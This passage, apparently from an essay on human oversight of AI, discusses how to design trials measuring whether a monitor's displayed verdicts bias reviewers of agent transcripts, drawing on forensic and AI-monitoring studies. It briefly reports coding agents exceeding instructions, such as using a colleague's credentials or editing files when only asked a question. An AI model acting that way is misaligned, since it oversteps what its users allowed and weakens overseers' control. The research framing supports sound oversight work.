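These figures assume that every judgment is independent, but judgments by one person tend to resemble each other. If a careless reviewer misses one planted problem, they are more likely to miss the next, so 20 judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment from each of 20 people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by a design effect of

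1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of wrong-verdict judgments per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The trial then needs about 840 judgments per arm, or 43 reviewers.

| Correlation within a reviewer | Judgments needed per arm | Reviewers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 15 |
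| 0.03 | 455 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 841 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 1,392 | 70 |

Nobody has published this correlation for people reviewing AI flags, so a company would have to estimate it in a pilot. Beck and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.25 for people who checked ten tables each. If that came entirely from similarity among each person's answers, the correlation would be about 0.03.

Giving each reviewer more cases reduces the number of reviewers needed, but only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, raising the number of wrong-verdict cases per person from 20 to 50 reduces the reviewers needed per arm from 43 to 35. Even with unlimited cases, the trial would need 29 per arm, because the remaining uncertainty comes from sampling so few people.

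Wrong verdicts may also be scarce. If only 2% of verdicts are wrong, a reviewer has to check 1,000 items to see 20 wrong verdicts. That is less than a day's work for a moderator who takes 20 seconds per post, but 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks, for someone who spends 48 minutes on each agent transcript. Four arms of 43 people would have to complete 172,000 reviews, far too many for a team that reads 50 transcripts a week.

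Planting wrong verdicts makes the trial shorter. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, each reviewer needs only 200 items, or about four weeks of transcripts. But reviewers who see a wrong verdict in one case in ten may become more careful than those who see one in fifty. The company can choose between a quick trial that may understate the harm and a slow one that reproduces normal conditions. It could also drop two of the arms and compare only the hidden verdict with its current display, which would halve the number of people needed.

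The company needs these sample sizes for each kind of wrong verdict it wants to assess separately. A trial with 20 wrong verdicts per reviewer, split between false flags, failures to name a second problem and severity ratings that are too low, could detect a ten-point rise in errors overall but might easily miss a rise that affected only second problems.

### Randomising people or cases

So far, each reviewer has belonged to one arm. Alternatively, every reviewer could work in both conditions, with the verdict shown or hidden at random for each case. A careless reviewer then adds errors to both sides of the comparison, and these largely cancel out. Under the same assumptions, with ten wrong-verdict cases in each condition, the trial would need about 27 reviewers in total instead of 86. The saving is smaller if the verdict affects some reviewers much more than others.

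However, a reviewer should not see the same item in both conditions, because Kunar points out that people search images better when they have seen them before. The trial can avoid this by using two lists of equally difficult items. Every reviewer judges both lists, but half see the verdicts only for the first list and the other half see them only for the second.

The greater risk is carry-over, in which seeing the verdict in one case affects how a reviewer handles later ones. A moderator who has seen 500 verdicts may know what the monitor tends to flag and guess the hidden ones. They may also have become used to searching quickly and continue to do so when no verdict appears. Both effects make the two conditions more alike, so the trial underestimates the difference between always showing the verdict and never showing it.

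In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. They define four effects that a trial could estimate at any point in time. The following figures, from the tenth week of an imaginary trial, illustrate these effects. Reviewers who have never seen a verdict make errors in 20% of cases where the verdict is wrong. The error rate in these cases is 24% for reviewers who see verdicts for the first time that week, 30% for those who have seen them from the start, and 23% for those who saw them for nine weeks and then lost them.

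| Effect | Comparison in week ten | Rise in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always shown, compared with never shown | 10 points |
| Immediate | Shown for the first time, compared with never shown | 4 points |
| Habituation | Always shown, compared with shown for the first time | 6 points |
| Skilling | Just taken away, compared with never shown | 3 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a one-day experiment would measure only the four-point immediate effect and miss most of the harm, which developed as people got used to the verdicts. The skilling effect shows whether working with the AI has made people worse at doing the task without it, which matters if the monitor breaks down.

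In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with an algorithm more often when they have recently seen more of its verdicts. If a case-by-case trial randomly shows the verdict in half the cases, reviewers eventually build up only half the habit. With the figures above, the trial would measure a rise of about 7 points (4 + 3) instead of 10. The model assumes that earlier verdicts don't affect cases where the verdict is hidden. If they also make people worse at those cases, the measured difference shrinks further.

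The trial would also underestimate how often reviewers tire of false flags and start ignoring the monitor, because they would see half as many wrong verdicts. Measuring error rates separately for right and wrong verdicts can distinguish this habit from growing deference, since deference leads to more errors when the verdict is wrong and neglect leads to more when it is right.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and the rest lose it at different times. At each point, the researchers compare people who have just gained or lost the algorithm with people whose access has not changed.

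In simulations where repeated exposure could raise agreement with the algorithm by up to 10 percentage points, this design needed more than about 830 participants to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. If exposure could raise agreement by 20 points, about 175 were enough. A large social media platform could recruit that many moderators, but an AI developer with a handful of transcript reviewers would do better to randomise cases and treat the result as a probable underestimate of the long-term harm.

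The Dane County trial randomised cases. According to Wang and Baiocchi, Imai and colleagues had earlier analysed the trial and found no sign that showing the recommendation in one case affected decisions in later ones, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

When a company randomises reviewers, those who share an office may tell each other where the monitor goes wrong. The company can reduce this by assigning whole teams to an arm, but it then has fewer independent units to compare. It should also avoid updating the monitor during the trial, because reviewers would be adapting to a changing monitor.

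### Changing the order instead of hiding the verdict

Some companies will not want to hide verdicts from reviewers, even briefly. They can still learn how much the verdict influences reviewers by randomly changing part of it.

Dror and Wertheim (2011) studied fingerprint examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. When police find a print at a crime scene, software searches a database and lists similar prints, with the most likely match first. An examiner then compares the listed prints with the one from the scene and decides whether any came from the same person. The researchers gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 such lists as part of their normal casework. When a list included the true match, they varied its position from first to last.

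The position of the true match affected how often examiners wrongly rejected it or called the comparison inconclusive. When examiners wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to choose a print from the top of the list, even if the true match was further down. Position mattered most when examiners made the comparison quickly. The similarity scores shown for the matching prints had no effect.

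The researchers chose the positions themselves, so they could tell that the order affected the decisions without asking anyone to work from an unranked list. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) add in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, so the order influenced their search as well as their conclusions.

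A monitor that lists six suspicious passages in a transcript could show them in random order. If reviewers confirmed the same passage more often when it came first, they would be giving weight to the ranking and not only to the evidence. But this method would miss a reviewer who accepted all six findings without reading them, because the order wouldn't affect their answers. It also wouldn't show whether reviewers would have found a seventh problem without the list.

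Stewart and Kukucka tested a similar method on 149 online workers. Participants compared a photograph of a robber with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found, none of whom was the robber. The candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, assigned at random. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.2) than those with the middle (3.6) and lowest scores (3.2). But when they had to identify the robber, they chose the three about equally often.

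Measuring only similarity ratings would have suggested a larger practical effect than measuring identifications. Similarly, in transcript review, a displayed score could change the severity reviewers record without changing which cases they escalate, so a trial should measure both. There are also ethical limits on what a trial can randomise. Shuffling genuine findings gives reviewers no false information, but invented scores do, so they should be used only on cases where the company can prevent any real consequences.

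At least one fingerprint service is considering random order as a permanent safeguard. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a plan to remove the similarity score and shuffle the list of candidates, but calls for more research on how this would affect examiners' results and workload.

### Blind labels in current AI research

AI researchers already have people judge transcripts without seeing the monitor's verdict, because they need independent answers to check the monitor against. Reviewers in the hidden arm would do the same task.

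In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) used a monitor based on GPT-5 to detect when an irrelevant detail had influenced another model's reasoning. People labelled 120 of the cases without seeing the monitor's answers and agreed with it on 88.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73.

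In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied coding agents that exceed their instructions, for example by using a colleague's credentials. An annotator read 30 transcripts without seeing the AI judge's verdict or the agent's identity. The annotator could not decide two cases and agreed with the judge on 25 of the other 28. In the three disagreements, the user had only asked a question, but the agent had edited a file, changing only comments or documentation. The annotator had not counted these edits as violations. Lim and Neo then reread the rules, which prohibited any edit, and concluded that the judge was right.

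Their reading of the rules seems correct, but a verdict can still influence a blind study at this step. Someone who knows which answer came from the AI when settling a disagreement may defer to it or be too eager to find it wrong, so a trial should have a third person settle disagreements without knowing which answer is the AI's. That person should also recheck some cases where the annotator and the AI agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

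Neither study had a group that saw the verdicts, so neither can show what effect seeing them would have had. Adding one would take little preparation, because the researchers had already collected the transcripts, the monitor's answers and independent labels. They could give the same transcripts to new annotators and show each annotator the verdicts for a random half. Thirty transcripts would be far too few to measure the effect, but several laboratories using the same instructions could combine their results.
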